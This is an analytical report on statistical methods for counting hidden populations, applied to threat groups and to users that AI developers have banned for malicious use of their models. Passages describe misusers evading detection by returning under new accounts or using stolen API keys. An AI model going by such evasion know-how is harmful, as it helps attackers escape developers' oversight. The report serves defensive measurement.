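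From these probabilities it follows that the average λ among groups never seen is about f₁/f₀, and the average among groups seen exactly once is about 2f₂/f₁. Groups that have never been seen should be no more active, on average, than groups seen once. So f₁/f₀ can be at most 2f₂/f₁, and rearranging gives

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example, at least 60² / (2 × 30) = 60 groups are missing, so the population contains at least 210. If every group were equally active, the bound would equal the true number. The more the groups differ in activity, the further the true number can exceed the bound.

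The bound holds on average, so the estimate from a particular sample can be higher than the true number. Chao tested the formula on 14 sets of counts of Edinburgh's taxis, when there were known to be 420. The estimates ranged from 253 to 691, and five were too high. Chao's preferred interval for the invented example runs from 181 to 265. The lower end is a cautious minimum for the population, but the population could be larger than 265 because the interval covers only the uncertainty in the bound.

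Zelterman's estimator starts from the same two counts but uses them differently. It takes λ = 2f₂/f₁, which is 1 here, as the rate for every group on the list. A group with an average of one sighting has a chance of e^(−1), or 37%, of never being seen. The 150 groups are therefore about 63% of the total:

N = S / (1 − e^(−2f₂/f₁)) = 150 / 0.632 ≈ 237

Böhning and van der Heijden (2009), in *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches*, recommend Zelterman's estimator when groups differ in ways nobody has measured. They argue that λ depends only on groups seen once or twice, which are likely to resemble the missing ones most, so a few very active groups can't distort it. In their data on drug users at treatment centres in Bangkok, where 98% appeared once or twice, Zelterman's and Chao's estimates were within 2% of each other.

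The gap is wider in the invented example because 60 of the 150 groups appeared at least three times. If every group had an average of one sighting, only about 13 would have appeared that often. Some groups must be much more active than that, and they were probably unlikely to be missed. Chao's formula simply adds these groups to the total, but Zelterman's treats them as if they too had a 37% chance of being missed. So 237 could be higher than the true number.

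Both estimators are sensitive to duplicates. If 20 of the 60 groups seen once were really ten groups, each seen twice under different names, Chao's estimate would fall from 210 to 160 and Zelterman's from 237 to about 162.

### Will the next incident come from a new group?

The chance that the next sighting will be of a group nobody has seen before is easier to estimate than the number of unseen groups. The Good-Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of groups seen once by the total number of sightings. If the 150 groups account for 400 sightings, the chance is 60/400, or 15%.

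If we remove one of the 400 sightings at random, there is a 60 in 400 chance that its group doesn't appear among the other 399, which would make it a sighting of a new group. The method assumes that the next sighting resembles the earlier ones, so it would fail if a new AI model suddenly brought in many newcomers.

This 15% is a share of incidents, so it reveals little about how many groups are missing. Sixty moderately active groups could be responsible for it, or ten thousand that hardly ever attack. Dividing the 150 known groups by 85% gives a total of about 176, but this assumes that unseen groups are as active as known ones. A defender can use the Good-Turing figure directly to judge whether known groups account for most attacks, but not to estimate how many groups might obtain a dangerous AI model, because a group that rarely attacks may still be capable.

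### Different populations, same data

Suppose the 150 groups do come from a population of 210, but there are also 10,000 others, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of being seen. On average, these extra groups would add one sighting to the records. Nobody could tell that the true population was about 10,210 because 61 groups were seen once instead of 60. The same problem arises with two lists. The 400 noisy and secretive groups described earlier would produce the same overlap as 171 groups that each had a 70% chance of being on each list.

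Good doubted that researchers could usually estimate more than a lower bound on the number of species, because there may always be a great many extremely rare ones. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It also shows how far common estimators can diverge on real data. In one dataset, 2,586 gene fragments came from 1,825 different genes. Chao's formula estimates that about 5,900 genes were active in all, while the method based on Good-Turing gives about 4,100, a third estimator gives almost 10,000, and a fourth gives a negative number.

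Assuming a particular shape for the variation in capture chances gives a definite estimate, but one that depends on the shape chosen. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) cites a finding by Link that simple models can fit the observed counts almost identically and still imply very different numbers of unseen individuals. In a small, well-known dataset, researchers caught 68 snowshoe hares over six occasions, and models that fitted about equally well put the population anywhere from 76 to 92. The upper ends of their 95% intervals were 86 and 153.

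Johndrow and colleagues explain why this happens. A caught hare that had a 50% chance of being caught at least once stands for two hares in the population, while one that had a 0.1% chance stands for a thousand. The estimate therefore depends most on the animals that researchers are least likely to catch. Even if the researchers knew these chances exactly for each animal they caught, the average squared error of the estimate could be infinite. This happens when capture chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which does not seem unusual for a population.

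They respond by estimating something narrower: the number of individuals whose chance of appearing on at least one list is above a threshold, α. This "observable" population excludes those who are nearly impossible to see, and the error in estimating its size is bounded. For the hares, the estimate was about 80 at every threshold they used.

The threshold α should depend on how much data there is. Johndrow and colleagues give a formula for the chance of seeing at least one member of any subgroup that makes up a given share of the population. For a list of 150 groups, α has to be about 0.2 to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one member of every subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population. The estimate would then cover only groups with at least a one-in-five chance of being listed.

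They also tested the idea on simulated populations of 2,000. With their preferred flexible model, the typical error was about 800 for the whole population, but roughly 120 to 210 for observable populations with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25. Models that assumed the wrong shape often gave wrong estimates with too little uncertainty, and in most of these cases their 95% intervals missed the true total in all 200 attempts.

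This solution works well for some purposes. A public health agency, for example, might reasonably care most about the people its clinics have some chance of reaching. The solution is less helpful for counting capable attackers, because the people it leaves out may include the most skilled. The threshold also depends on the observers, not just the attackers. If security companies got better at detecting intrusions, the observable population would grow even if no new attackers had appeared.

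### Which figures are bounds?

In the two-list example, the firmest minimum is 250, the number of different groups on the lists. This count requires correct matching but no statistical model. The estimate of 300 is a guess that assumes the lists are independent. It becomes a cautious lower estimate if there is good reason to think the lists are positively dependent, as they would be if easily noticed groups were likely to appear on both. Even then, turnover and missed matches would have to be small, because both raise the estimate.

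Chao's estimate of 210 is more defensible as a lower bound because it allows groups to differ in how active they are. It still assumes a closed population and correct matching, and the lower end of its interval, 181, is safer to quote than 210. Zelterman's estimate of 237 is a guess, as is any single total from a log-linear model, however many lists the model uses.

None of these methods gives a reliable upper bound. Mao and Lindsay prove that a method whose upper limit is valid for every possible population must often give an infinite limit. If a sample has found half of the groups, their result implies that a valid 95% upper limit would be infinite at least 59% of the time. A finite limit has to come from other evidence, such as staff numbers. The methods also require every member of the population to have some chance of being seen, so neither the lower bounds nor the guesses include capable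 actors that have never attacked anyone.

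## What has capture-recapture found about criminals and cyberattacks?

Criminologists have applied capture-recapture to police records since the early 1980s, and researchers have used it to study online crime since at least 2007. The estimates are usually several times the number of offenders or attacks on record. Nobody knows the true totals, so the estimates can only be judged by examining the data and how much the results change under different assumptions.

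### Offenders in police records

Rossmo and Routledge (1990), in *Estimating the size of criminal populations*, used police records to estimate the number of fugitives in Vancouver in 1984 and street prostitutes there in 1986–87. Some people were much harder to find than others, so a potentially large group of offenders barely appeared in the records, which makes the estimate too low. People also changed their behaviour after an encounter with the police and reappeared less often than expected, which makes the estimate too high. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out, and Rossmo and Routledge used data collected independently of the police to correct them.

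Later studies had more data and a better way of handling differences between offenders. *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen, 2003) used counts of how often the Dutch police had caught each person for drunk driving or for having an illegal gun. Arrests were assumed to follow a Poisson distribution whose rate depends on a person's age, sex, region and criminal record. As with the snowshoe hares, each person caught then stands for others who were not. *Point and interval estimation of the population size* (van der Heijden, Bustami and colleagues, 2003) applied the same model to illegal immigrants. *Estimating Criminal Populations from Administrative Registers* (Baldassarini, Chiariello and Tuoto, 2019) studied drug-trafficking suspects in Italy with a version of Zelterman's estimator that also takes account of personal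 characteristics.

| Population | Period | People on record | On record more than once | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal gun owners, five Dutch police regions | 1998–99 | 2,638 | 77 | 62,722 | 43,973–81,471 |
| Drunk drivers, same regions | 2000 | 9,419 | 542 | 113,771 | 99,857–127,685 |
| Illegal immigrants not expelled after arrest, four Dutch cities | 1995 | 1,880 | 235 | 12,690 | 7,186–18,194 |
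| Drug-trafficking suspects, Italy | 2013 | 36,584 | 6,829 | 181,460 | 174,264–188,656 |

The intervals understate the uncertainty. Without any personal characteristics in the model, the estimate for illegal immigrants was 7,080, with an interval of 6,363 to 7,797. Adding age, sex and nationality raised it to 12,690, far outside that interval, because the simpler model had undercounted the people who were hardest to catch. A statistical test showed that differences between people remained even in the fuller model, so van der Heijden and colleagues treat 12,690 as an underestimate. The same is true of the figure for drunk drivers. The test found no remaining differences among gun owners, but with only 77 repeat offenders it had little power to detect any.

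Arrests can also remove people from the population. The Dutch police had files on another 2,036 immigrants whom the authorities expelled. Fewer than 2% of them appeared in the records again that year, compared with 12.5% of those who stayed. The researchers left the expelled group out because its low rate of repeat arrests would have suggested a huge hidden population.

Like all capture-recapture estimates, these leave out people with no chance of being caught, such as someone with a gun buried at home. Van der Heijden and colleagues argue that this omission matters little, because a gun hidden that well is no threat. The argument doesn't apply to hackers, since a team that has never attacked anyone could start as soon as it had a suitable AI model.

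The Italian researchers' register had no names, only each suspect's sex and date and place of birth, so two people who shared all three would look like one repeat offender. To find out how often this happened, the researchers drew a sample of the same size from a labour survey in which they knew everyone's identity. About 1.4% of the matches were accidental. Correcting for them raised the estimate by only 3,049, while taking account of whether suspects had acted with others raised it by about 30,000. The same check would be hard to run on threat groups, because nobody has a large sample of them with known identities.

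### Phishing and stolen data

Phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to trick people into giving up passwords, leaves far more traces than most crimes. Weaver and Collins (2007), in *Fishing for phishes*, compared two reports of phishing sites over 80 days. They grouped sites that behaved alike into scams, and separately counted the blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that hosted the sites. They estimated that the reports had captured about 80% of the address blocks but only about 40% of the scams, which would make the true number of scams about two and a half times the number observed.

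Counts of phishing emails or websites don't show how many criminals are involved. In *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, Moore and Clayton (2010) wrote that they had attributed two-thirds of all phishing email to a single gang, but on a closer look thought it might be several gangs sharing equipment and copying each other. The other third was probably the work of individuals, yet it accounted for at least 95% of the hacked websites. A count of websites would therefore miss most of what the largest operation did.

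Their data also show one reason two lists of phishing sites might overlap too little. Banks hire companies to get fake sites removed, and those companies don't share what they find. Sites known to the company hired to remove them lasted 13 hours on average, and more than half of these had gone before the researchers could check them. Sites known only to a competitor lasted 112 hours on average. If one company finds a site and has it removed within hours, another has little time to find it too, so the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

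Macdonald (2016), a master's thesis, comes closer to counting criminals. It applied Zelterman's estimator to three websites used to trade stolen financial data, to estimate how many buyers, vendors, money launderers and facilitators were active in a year. Few of them appeared on more than one site. Macdonald concluded that the sites were better understood as one collective market, much larger than anyone could observe. But the low overlap could also mean that the markets really were separate, or that people used a different name on each site. These explanations imply very different numbers of people, and the overlap alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

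### Ransomware attacks in the Netherlands

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of cyberattacks. It combined three lists of attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. One came from police reports, and another from the country's leading incident-response firm, which helps victims recover and negotiate. The third came from leak pages, websites where attackers name victims who refuse to pay. Matching the records by company name, size and date identified 477 separate attacks, of which 371 were only in the police reports.

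Some victims are more likely than others to appear on each of the three lists. Small companies often can't afford an incident-response firm, for example, and attackers may prefer to publish well-known names. The researchers therefore fitted log-linear models that accounted for company size, and chose between them using a score that penalises extra terms more heavily than AIC does. In the chosen model, the police and incident-response lists can depend on each other, but police reports and leak pages are independent once company size and the involvement of an incident-response firm are known.

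The paper reports totals of 138 attacks on large companies, 219 on medium ones and about 2,705 on small ones, but the published data show that these totals count the recorded attacks twice. One of the paper's simpler models assumes that the chance of the police knowing about an attack depends only on the company's size. The other two lists contain 27 attacks on large companies, and the police knew of 18 of them, or two for every one they missed. The police also knew of 30 attacks that were on neither of the other lists, so they probably missed about 15 more that were also on neither list. Adding those 15 to the 57 recorded attacks gives 72, which matches the figure for this model in the paper's comparison of models. The same calculation reproduces the paper's figures of 111 for medium companies and 1,182 for small ones, so the figures in that comparison already include the recorded attacks.

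The figures in that comparison are therefore totals, which already include the recorded attacks. For the chosen model they are 81, 131 and 2,373. Meurs and colleagues treat them as the number of attacks missing from the lists, so they count the recorded attacks twice.

| Company size | Attacks on any list | Published total | Corrected total | 95% interval | Share on any list, published | Share on any list, corrected |
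|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 250 employees) | 57 | 138 | 81 | 55–123 | 41% | 71% |
| Medium (51–250) | 88 | 219 | 131 | 98–190 | 40% | 67% |
| Small (1–50) | 332 | 2,705 | 2,373 | 1,273–7,057 | 12% | 14% |

The correction reverses one of the paper's main findings, that most attacks on large and medium companies go unreported. The paper also describes the 41% and 40% as shares reported to the police, although they cover all three lists. On the corrected totals, the police knew about 59% of attacks on large companies, 57% on medium ones and 13% on small ones. The researchers consider the estimate for small companies unreliable. It is at least plausible that few small victims go to the police, since earlier research found reporting rates of 3% to 5% for Deadbolt, a type of ransomware that mainly hits individuals and small businesses.

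Even the corrected totals depend heavily on the assumption that police reports and leak pages are independent of each other. When the researchers dropped it, the totals rose to 169 for large companies, 274 for medium ones and 11,978 for small ones. Only about a third of attacks on large and medium companies would then be on any list. This model did slightly better on AIC and slightly worse on the score the researchers used. They attribute the jump to the small-company data, because refitting the models without those companies returned the totals to 81 for large companies and 130 for medium ones.

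That is somewhat reassuring, but we have a reason outside the data to expect the lists to be dependent. A company that refuses to pay may be more likely to appear on a leak page and also to go to the police, while one that pays quietly may appear on neither list. If so, the figures of 81 and 131 are too low.

Meurs and colleagues also compare their results with the Cybersecurity Monitor, a survey of businesses by Statistics Netherlands. In the survey, 4.0% of large companies and 2.3% of medium ones reported a ransomware attack in 2021, falling to 2.3% and 1.4% in 2022. The paper's estimates are 1.3% a year for large companies and 0.6% for medium ones. Removing the double counting lowers these to about 0.8% and 0.3%. The survey's average over the two years is about four times the lowered estimate for large companies and more than five times the one for medium companies.

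The researchers nevertheless conclude that the two sources agree, because most of the survey's rates fall within their confidence intervals. But those intervals are for the risk over four years, while the survey's rates are for one year. The researchers also suggest that the survey's rates might be higher because it may include failed attacks and companies harmed only because a supplier was attacked.

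Other answers in the survey support that explanation. About 48% of the large companies that had been attacked said they had told the police. The study's figures imply that the Netherlands had roughly 2,600 large companies, so the police should have received about 80 reports from them in 2021 and 2022 alone. The linked police data contain 48 such reports for all four years. The survey and the police records don't seem to measure the same thing, so the survey can't confirm the estimate, whichever model the researchers had chosen.

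### The dispute over modern slavery

A similar method led to a more public argument about victims of modern slavery. In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser at Britain's Home Office, estimated that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. He used lists of 2,744 people kept by the police, charities and other organisations. Critics, including John Whitehead and colleagues, called the method unreliable for this purpose. Few victims were on more than one list, so the estimate could depend on a handful of cases and on which interactions between lists the analyst included.

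Defenders of the method responded by improving it. Lax Chan, Silverman and Kyle Vincent (2021) developed a procedure for lists with little or no overlap, including a way to choose the model and calculate an interval. This partly answers the critics' objection about sparse data. Olivier Binette and Rebecca Steorts (2022) tested estimators on parts of the data where the right answer is known. For example, an analyst can treat one list as the whole population and check whether its overlaps with the other lists give the correct length. This can expose a bad model, but a model that passes could still be wrong about victims who are on no list.

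### What the better estimates have in common

The more precise estimates come from data with many repeat sightings. In the Italian register, 6,829 people appeared more than once, and the interval extends only 4% either side of the estimate. The data on Dutch gun owners had 77 repeat offenders, and the interval extends 30% either side. Only 12 of the 332 recorded ransomware attacks on small companies were on more than one list, and the upper end of that interval is more than five times the lower end.

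Reliable matching also matters, and a registered company or a person with a known date of birth is much easier to recognise on a second list than a username or a threat cluster. A short study period helps keep the population closed but leaves less time for repeat sightings. The drunk-driving study covered one year and the phishing study 80 days. The ransomware study could cover four years because it counted attacks, which can't leave the population once they have happened, whereas a hacking group can disband.

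Most of these studies count individuals or attacks, and it is hard to estimate the number of capable organisations from either. For example, the estimated 81 attacks on large Dutch companies could have come from 81 teams or from five. The leak-page data that Meurs and colleagues used are better suited to counting organisations. They link more than 12,000 victims worldwide to 134 ransomware groups, so many of the groups must appear repeatedly. But the data leave out spies, because a group appears in them only if it publishes its victims' names.

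## Can lists of threat groups and of banned AI users be combined in this way?

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of threat groups. The closest work is the Dutch ransomware study by Meurs and colleagues, which matched victims across lists and so estimated the number of attacks rather than attackers. Saha and colleagues compared the groups in ATT&CK and Malpedia, and applying the two-list formula to their figures gives about 840 groups. That estimate depends on assumptions that these catalogues clearly violate, and AI developers' lists of banned users fit those assumptions even less well.

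### An illustration with real lists

Of the 152 groups in ATT&CK, 145 are also among the 800 in Malpedia, so the simple formula gives

N = 152 × 800 / 145 ≈ 839

The catalogues name 807 different groups between them, so about 32 would be missing from both. The interval for the total, based on the logarithm of the number missing, runs from 821 to 880. These figures only illustrate the method, and the interval is narrow because it accounts for chance alone.

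Malpedia contains 95% of ATT&CK's groups, and the formula assumes that it also contains 95% of all groups. The estimate of how many groups are missing therefore depends on the seven ATT&CK groups that Malpedia lacks. If it had lacked 14, the estimated total would have been 881.

The three lists that Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues merged allow a second calculation. They had 562, 692 and 430 entries, with 884 different groups between them. If the lists were independent, the share of groups missing from all three would be the product of the shares missing from each. A total of about 937 fits. The lists would then lack 40%, 26% and 54% of the groups, and 5.7% of the groups, or 53, would be on none of them. (This assumes that all the duplicates were between lists, with none inside a single list.)

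The figures 839 and 937 come from much the same sources, so neither confirms the other. One of the three lists draws on Malpedia and another on ATT&CK. The third comes from MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data, which also supplies data to Malpedia.

### Which way the errors push

The table shows how each error alone would change the estimate of 839. The error sizes are invented, except for the seven unmatched groups.

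| Supposed error | The estimate of 839 is | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Malpedia has all seven unmatched ATT&CK groups under other names | Too high | 800 |
| 100 of the entries found only in Malpedia are duplicates of others there | Too high | 734 |
| Half of the groups have disbanded | Too high, as a count of active groups | 420 |
| 20 of the 145 matches join groups that are really separate | Too low | 973 |
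| Groups on one list are likelier to be on the other (odds ratio of 10) | Too low | 1,123 |
| 1,000 groups have no chance of appearing on either list | Too low | 1,839 |

Missed aliases raise the estimate. In the invented example of lists with 150 and 200 names, they raise it by a quarter. They can raise it less with the real catalogues, because only seven ATT&CK groups remain to be matched.

False matches could do more damage. Saha and colleagues removed words such as "group" before matching names and aliases, and they acknowledge that some matches may be wrong. A loosely used alias could easily join two groups that may be separate. For example, some analysts treat APT19 and Deep Panda as one group, but MITRE considers the public evidence unclear.

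Copying between the lists has the same effect, because it makes the overlap too large. Malpedia incorporates MISP's list of threat actors. In a copy of that list hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the entry for a group called Operation Dust Storm cites the group's ATT&CK page. A group can therefore pass from ATT&CK into Malpedia without anyone finding it independently. The two catalogues also rely on many of the same reports. Malpedia indexes 522 of the 930 report links in ATT&CK and uses 194 of the 218 websites ATT&CK links to. If Malpedia had copied all of ATT&CK, the overlap would have been complete, and the formula would have given an estimate of zero missing groups, however many existed.

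Even without copying, a famous group is more likely to be on both lists. Saha and colleagues found that 138 of ATT&CK's 152 groups had some software linked to them, compared with 220 of Malpedia's 800. This suggests that ATT&CK mostly contains well-documented groups, which are likely to be in Malpedia too. An odds ratio of 10 would mean that ATT&CK contains 18% of the groups in Malpedia but 2% of the groups outside it. That is plausible, and it would raise the estimated number of missing groups from 32 to 316.

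Unlike two yearly lists, these catalogues have built up over many years, so with turnover the formula estimates something closer to the number of groups that analysts have ever reported than the number active now. Splits also cause double counting. ATT&CK has separate entries for Lazarus Group and Andariel, a North Korean group that MITRE also describes as a subset of Lazarus.

The estimate of 839 can't serve as a lower bound, since duplicates alone could put the true number below it. The 807 names are a better starting point, but that count should also be reduced. Cutting it by a fifth, like the share of clusters that Mandiant had merged or eliminated by 2020, would leave about 640 groups. A stricter count would include only the 418 groups for which Saha and colleagues found any recorded behaviour. Several hundred is therefore a reasonable lower bound for the number of groups that analysts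 have publicly named at some time, most of them state-backed. Far fewer may be active today, and the catalogues don't show how many could do serious harm with an AI model.

### What AI developers count

AI developers have lists of users they have caught misusing their models. These would be more relevant than lists of threat groups, since everyone on them has at least tried to use AI for something the developer forbids. But developers publish only parts of these lists, and they don't all count the same things.

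OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts networks. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 of them between February 2024 and October 2025. They include scams and covert influence operations (campaigns to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them) as well as hacking. Some of OpenAI's later reports cover only one or two operations each. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts, and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a single operation in Cambodia.

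Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company, which makes Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the bans, chosen because there was enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK's techniques. The paper often calls the accounts "actors", but one actor can have many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single actor in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake news.

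Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. Their main evidence is that the share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. But that share could have risen even if the number of actors had fallen. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the increase.

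In its case studies, Anthropic gives each case a label beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group". GTG-50029 is one French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker), but GTG-34001 covers accounts tied to three Iranian institutions. GTG-50014 covers several crews with their own tools, all suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money for it. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. Counting the labels would therefore reveal little about how many people misuse Claude.

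Google mostly names groups that security companies already know. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, and the state-backed users in it came from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google*. The May 2026 edition draws on Mandiant's investigations and other research as well as on Gemini, Google's own model, so a group in it may not have used Gemini. Google may know about the group only because Mandiant investigated a break-in.

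These units can't be added together. Forty networks, 832 accounts and four countries could describe largely the same people or entirely different ones.

### Actors named by more than one company

Combining the lists requires recognising the same user on two of them. One of the clearest matches is GTG-20006, which used Claude in operations against Ukrainian and other European targets. Anthropic considers it consistent with Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29, which has an entry in ATT&CK. One of the group's methods was to break into companies that run hotel wifi and redirect guests to servers that delivered malware. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026 and called it CaptiveCrunch.

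OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a similar match, in which the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388, two names from the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one account was reportedly opened with an email address that had also sent phishing messages.

Both cases connect a banned AI user to another company's record of intrusions. Actors that two AI developers have both banned and publicly identified as the same are harder to find, although many probably exist. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that TEMP.Hex, a Chinese group also known as Mustang Panda, used Gemini and other AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

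Combining the lists is difficult partly because developers use different labels. Anthropic uses GTG numbers, while OpenAI invents names for operations, such as "Data Center Bandwagon". Even one company's labels can change. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is GTG-1002 in Guru and colleagues' study and apparently GTG-10002 in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Developers can also be unsure whether cases on their own lists are connected. OpenAI found that an account in one Chinese influence operation had posted images previously shared by accounts in another, but considered this too little evidence to prove a connection.

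The way developers find and ban users would also distort an estimate. Developers act on each other's information and on tips from outsiders. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scams after a lead from WhatsApp, for example, and Anthropic shares its findings with other companies. If one developer's ban helps another find the same actor, the estimate will be too low. But a banned user who returns under a new identity looks like a new actor, which makes the estimate too high. In October 2025, OpenAI reported the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. That was a recapture on a single list, but nobody knows how many other returning users OpenAI failed to recognise.

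Stolen access makes some users even harder to identify. The hacktivist behind GTG-50029 used only other people's API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the customer's expense. The activity therefore appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. If the developer counted each key as an actor, it would list several innocent customers and miss the hacktivist.

### Users whom no developer can ban

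People who run open-weight models on their own computers need no account with the developer, so this use never puts them on these lists. They can appear only if they also use a company's service. Otherwise, their chance of being listed is zero, and adding more developers' lists would not change that.

Suppose that 1,000 attackers use AI. Half use only open-weight models, and the other half use guarded services. Two developers each independently catch 20% of the attackers who use guarded services. Each would list 100 attackers, with about 20 in common, and the formula would give 100 × 100 / 20 = 500. That would be the right number for guarded services, but it would leave out the 500 attackers who use only open-weight models.

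Some of the others are found in different ways. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks* links some of it to Russia's APT28 and North Korea's UNC1069, and says the models involved include Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, which is open-weight. Investigators can find out which models such malware uses by examining it. But a phishing email or a corrected piece of code seldom shows which model was used to write it. OpenAI could see that the users it matched to UNK_DROPPITCH were looking into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but it could not tell whether they went ahead, or which model they used if they did.

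It would therefore be better to combine a developer's list with a list of intrusions, since investigators can find an intrusion whichever model the attacker used. Suppose a security company catches 20% of all 1,000 attackers. It would list 200, about 20 of whom would also be among the developer's 100, and the formula would give the right answer:

N = 100 × 200 / 20 = 1,000

This works only if the security company is equally likely to catch both kinds of attacker. People who avoid company services may well be more careful in general. If the security company caught 30% of the service users and only 10% of the open-weight users, it would still list 200 attackers, but about 30 of them would also be on the developer's list, so the estimate would be 667.

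### The data that would make it work

The companies would first need identifiers that appear in both kinds of record, such as the email address in OpenAI's case. Payment details, server addresses and malware files could also help. Anthropic already publishes server addresses and domains for some of its cases, but the data on the 832 accounts are anonymised, so outsiders can't match those accounts with anything. A neutral organisation could compare scrambled versions of the identifiers, so companies wouldn't have to show customer data to their competitors. It would still miss attackers who use a new address for everything. It could find out how often this happens by testing its matching on groups that several companies already agree are the same.

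Counts of incidents would also help, because a list of names doesn't show how often each actor was detected. If a developer recorded every month in which it detected each actor, analysts could use a version of Chao's lower bound called Chao2. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for undiscovered species, gives the formula. It has the same form as the original but counts the samples in which a species appears, and here each month would be a sample.

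Suppose that in two years a developer identifies 60 actors: 50 in one month only, eight in two months and two in three or more. The bound would be 60 + 50² / (2 × 8), or about 216. If the developer failed to recognise four of the eight when they returned, it would count 64 actors, 58 of them in one month and four in two, and the bound would more than double to about 485. Bans make this problem worse, because they are meant to prevent a second sighting. Developers would have to track attempts to return, including failed ones.

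Finally, analysts would need dates of activity, and ATT&CK rarely gives more than an approximate starting year. If every incident had a date, analysts could limit both lists to the same six months, so that fewer groups would form or disband during the period covered. They could also distinguish a user who came back after a ban from one who had been running two accounts at the same time. But a short period would yield fewer repeat sightings, and a group that attacks once every few years would probably not appear.

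## Can hidden attackers be counted by asking who knows them?

Capture-recapture misses hackers who could do serious harm but have never attacked anyone. Their friends or colleagues may still know what they can do. Network scale-up estimates the size of a hidden population by asking a sample of people how many of its members they know, so in principle it could count these hackers. But it relies on acquaintances who know what a hacker can do and are willing to report it, and the most dangerous attackers are likely to have few such acquaintances.

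The network scale-up method began with an attempt to count the people who died in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. *From hidden populations to social structure* (Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski, 2026) traces it to a 1989 paper by the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard with Eugene Johnsen, Peter Killworth and Scott Robinson, who asked residents whether they knew anyone who had died. In 1998 Killworth and colleagues derived the estimator that *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) identifies as the one researchers use most often.

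### From acquaintances to a total

The estimator assumes that members of the hidden group make up the same share of people's acquaintances as they do of the whole population. Let yᵢ be the number of hidden members that respondent i reports knowing, dᵢ the number of people respondent i knows, N the population and H the size of the hidden group. Then, on average,

yᵢ / dᵢ = H / N

One person's answer reveals very little, because most people know nobody in a small group. Adding up the answers of all respondents and solving for H gives

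H = N × (sum of yᵢ) / (sum of dᵢ)

Suppose 2,000 respondents in a country of 50 million each know 300 people. That makes 600,000 acquaintances, counting a person once for each respondent who knows them. If the respondents report that 12 of these acquaintances are hackers, the estimated number of hackers in the country is 50 million × 12 / 600,000, or 1,000.

Each report therefore stands for about 83 people. Laga and colleagues give the standard error as the square root of N × H / (sum of dᵢ), which is about 289 here, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 430 to 1,570. Smaller groups need much larger surveys. If the country had only 100 hackers, the same survey would produce 1.2 reports on average, and getting an average of 12 would take 20,000 respondents.

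Mistaken reports also distort the estimate more when the group is small. If one respondent in a hundred wrongly counted a friend who is merely good with computers, those 20 reports would add almost 1,700 nonexistent hackers to the estimate. Laga and colleagues note that people tend to overcount their acquaintances in small groups and undercount those in large ones.

Few people could say how many acquaintances they have, so researchers estimate that too. They first define what it means to know someone. A typical definition requires that both people recognise each other by sight or name, could get in touch, and have had contact in the past two years. One approach is to ask about family, neighbours, workmates and so on, then add up the answers. The more common one is to ask about groups whose size is on record:

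dᵢ = N × (members of those groups whom i knows) / (total size of those groups)

For example, a survey in a country of 50 million might ask about twenty first names, each shared by 50,000 people. Those million people are 2% of the population, so a respondent who knows six of them probably knows about 300 people in total. The Iranian study *Population Size Estimation of People Who Use Illicit Drugs and Alcohol* used an average of 308 acquaintances per person. First names work well because people almost always know their acquaintances' names, and a good selection of names balances out differences in age and ethnicity.

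### Three main errors

The most obvious problem is that people don't know everything about their acquaintances. In one study that Laga and colleagues describe, people with HIV said that only 49% of their relatives knew about their diagnosis. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the estimate by the share of acquaintances who know. If one in ten of the hackers' acquaintances knew about the hacking, the estimate of 1,000 would become 10,000. If the one-in-ten figure were wrong, the total would be wrong by the same factor.

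Members of a hidden group may also know unusually few or unusually many people. If hackers know 150 people on average and everyone else knows 300, a random respondent is only half as likely to know a given hacker as a given non-hacker, so the estimate will be half the true number. If the group is unusually sociable, the estimate will be too high.

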